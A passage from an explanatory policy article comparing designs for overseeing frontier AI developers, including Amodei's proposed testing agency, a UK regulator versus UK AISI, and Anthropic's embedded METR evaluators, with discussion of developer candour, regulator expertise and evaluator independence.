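Amodei doesn't want to rely on voluntary access permanently. In June he called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) includes both testing and embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. If Congress adopted these proposals, the agency could stop the hypothetical launch in America and limit its effects abroad, which no British regulator could do.

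His model is the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft before airlines can use them. But the agency lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work, a practice that drew heavy criticism after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people.

### The designs compared

| Design | Who decides on access? | Who decides what is published? | Who can act on a finding? | Who pays? |
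|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical institute with a statute (Tony Blair Institute) | Officials, under terms set after the act passes | The institute, within limits on trade secrets | The developer; ministers, if they hold interim powers | Taxpayers, perhaps with contributions from industry |
| UK AISI as regulator (ControlAI) | The regulator, through licences | Presumably the regulator | The AI Security Board | Presumably taxpayers or licence fees |
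| Dedicated regulator (Ada Lovelace Institute) | The regulator | Presumably the regulator | The regulator, through release conditions | Presumably taxpayers or a levy |
| Separate regulator and institute (Ritchie) | The law for the regulator; the developer for UK AISI | Each body, within its own limits | The regulator | Presumably taxpayers |
| Embedded evaluators (Anthropic and METR) | The developer | The evaluators, except for narrow removals | The developer | Probably METR |
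| Outside testers and a public agency (Amodei) | The law | Depends on the legislation | The agency | Depends on the legislation |

Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026) says that Google DeepMind's chief executive has also called for a dedicated oversight body, and that in the summer the White House was reportedly considering an independent regulator. Some of the companies that a regulator would supervise therefore support having one, though they might disagree with the Ada Lovelace Institute about what powers it should have.

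### Would a separate regulator know enough?

A new regulator would compete with UK AISI and the developers for the same few specialists. Funding would also be a problem. In 2024 the Tony Blair Institute contrasted the £10 million the government had given existing regulators to build their AI skills with the £400 million it had allocated to UK AISI until the end of the decade.

A regulator could borrow much of the institute's expertise. The think tank suggested that other regulators might share the institute's testing tools and access. Ritchie adds that one body dealing directly with developers would be more efficient than many regulators asking thousands of businesses to control a model they didn't build.

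But borrowing has limits in an emergency. If the developer challenged a delay on 5 March, the regulator would have to defend a test it had not run against engineers who knew the model better. Somebody from UK AISI would probably have to explain the result in court, which would involve the institute in enforcement it was meant to stay out of. The regulator therefore needs enough testers of its own to repeat a disputed test quickly.

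That duplication also has a benefit. If UK AISI had not itself approved the model, it could report a problem after launch without admitting an error of its own.

### Would a combined body lose candour?

Developers might tell testers less if the same people could stop a launch. Ritchie calls this a serious concern and gives it as his reason for keeping the testing body separate from the regulator. He points out that companies already trust UK AISI not to share confidential information with the competition and communications regulators, and that financial services dealt with a similar problem decades ago.

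He also doubts that developers will continue to be candid voluntarily. The institute now gives them a useful free service, but a warning from its testers could be evidence against them in a later negligence suit. As models become more dangerous, companies may prefer not to be warned.

A developer's incentive to help testers depends largely on whether it may launch after an incomplete test. Suppose testers would find the weak filters 30% of the time on their own and 80% of the time with the developer's help, and that finding them delays the launch. If the developer may launch after an incomplete test, helping raises its risk of delay from 30% to 80%, so it has a reason to withhold help. If no developer may launch until the testers have finished, and they can't finish without help, refusing guarantees a delay, while helping leaves a 20% chance of launching on time.

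These numbers are invented, and a developer could still offer just enough help to complete a poor test. But the second rule gives it a reason to cooperate even with a body that can punish it. Under that rule, a slow institute would also delay harmless models, so Parliament would need to set a deadline for the testers as well as the company.

### Can embedded evaluators stay independent?

Evaluators who share an office with a company's staff risk becoming too familiar with them, a problem that also worried America's bank and nuclear regulators. Anthropic compared its arrangement with the resident examiners in large banks, but admitted that the parallel was imperfect. The main difference is that a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot choose or dismiss its examiners.

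Having only six evaluators is another weakness. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He thinks they would spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and that the number of evaluators should grow with the models' abilities. Six people could still notice that a company had ignored a warning two weeks before a launch, if they knew where to look.

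When evaluators mostly check whether a company keeps its own promises, their work also depends on how good those promises are. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even the standards Anthropic wants others to copy "woefully inadequate". If he is right, METR could truthfully report that Anthropic had followed every rule even if its model were unsafe. METR may publish its own view of the risk, which reduces this problem, but Anthropic doesn't have to agree with it.

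One remedy is to have someone other than the developer choose the evaluators. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* recommends UK AISI as a tester because it has no commercial conflicts and works far from Silicon Valley. But American companies and their government might not accept British officials in their offices, and UK AISI could spare few staff. An American agency could instead appoint evaluators from an approved list for a fixed term, with fees paid from a common fund. The company would keep its right to protect trade secrets but could no longer replace an evaluator over a critical report.
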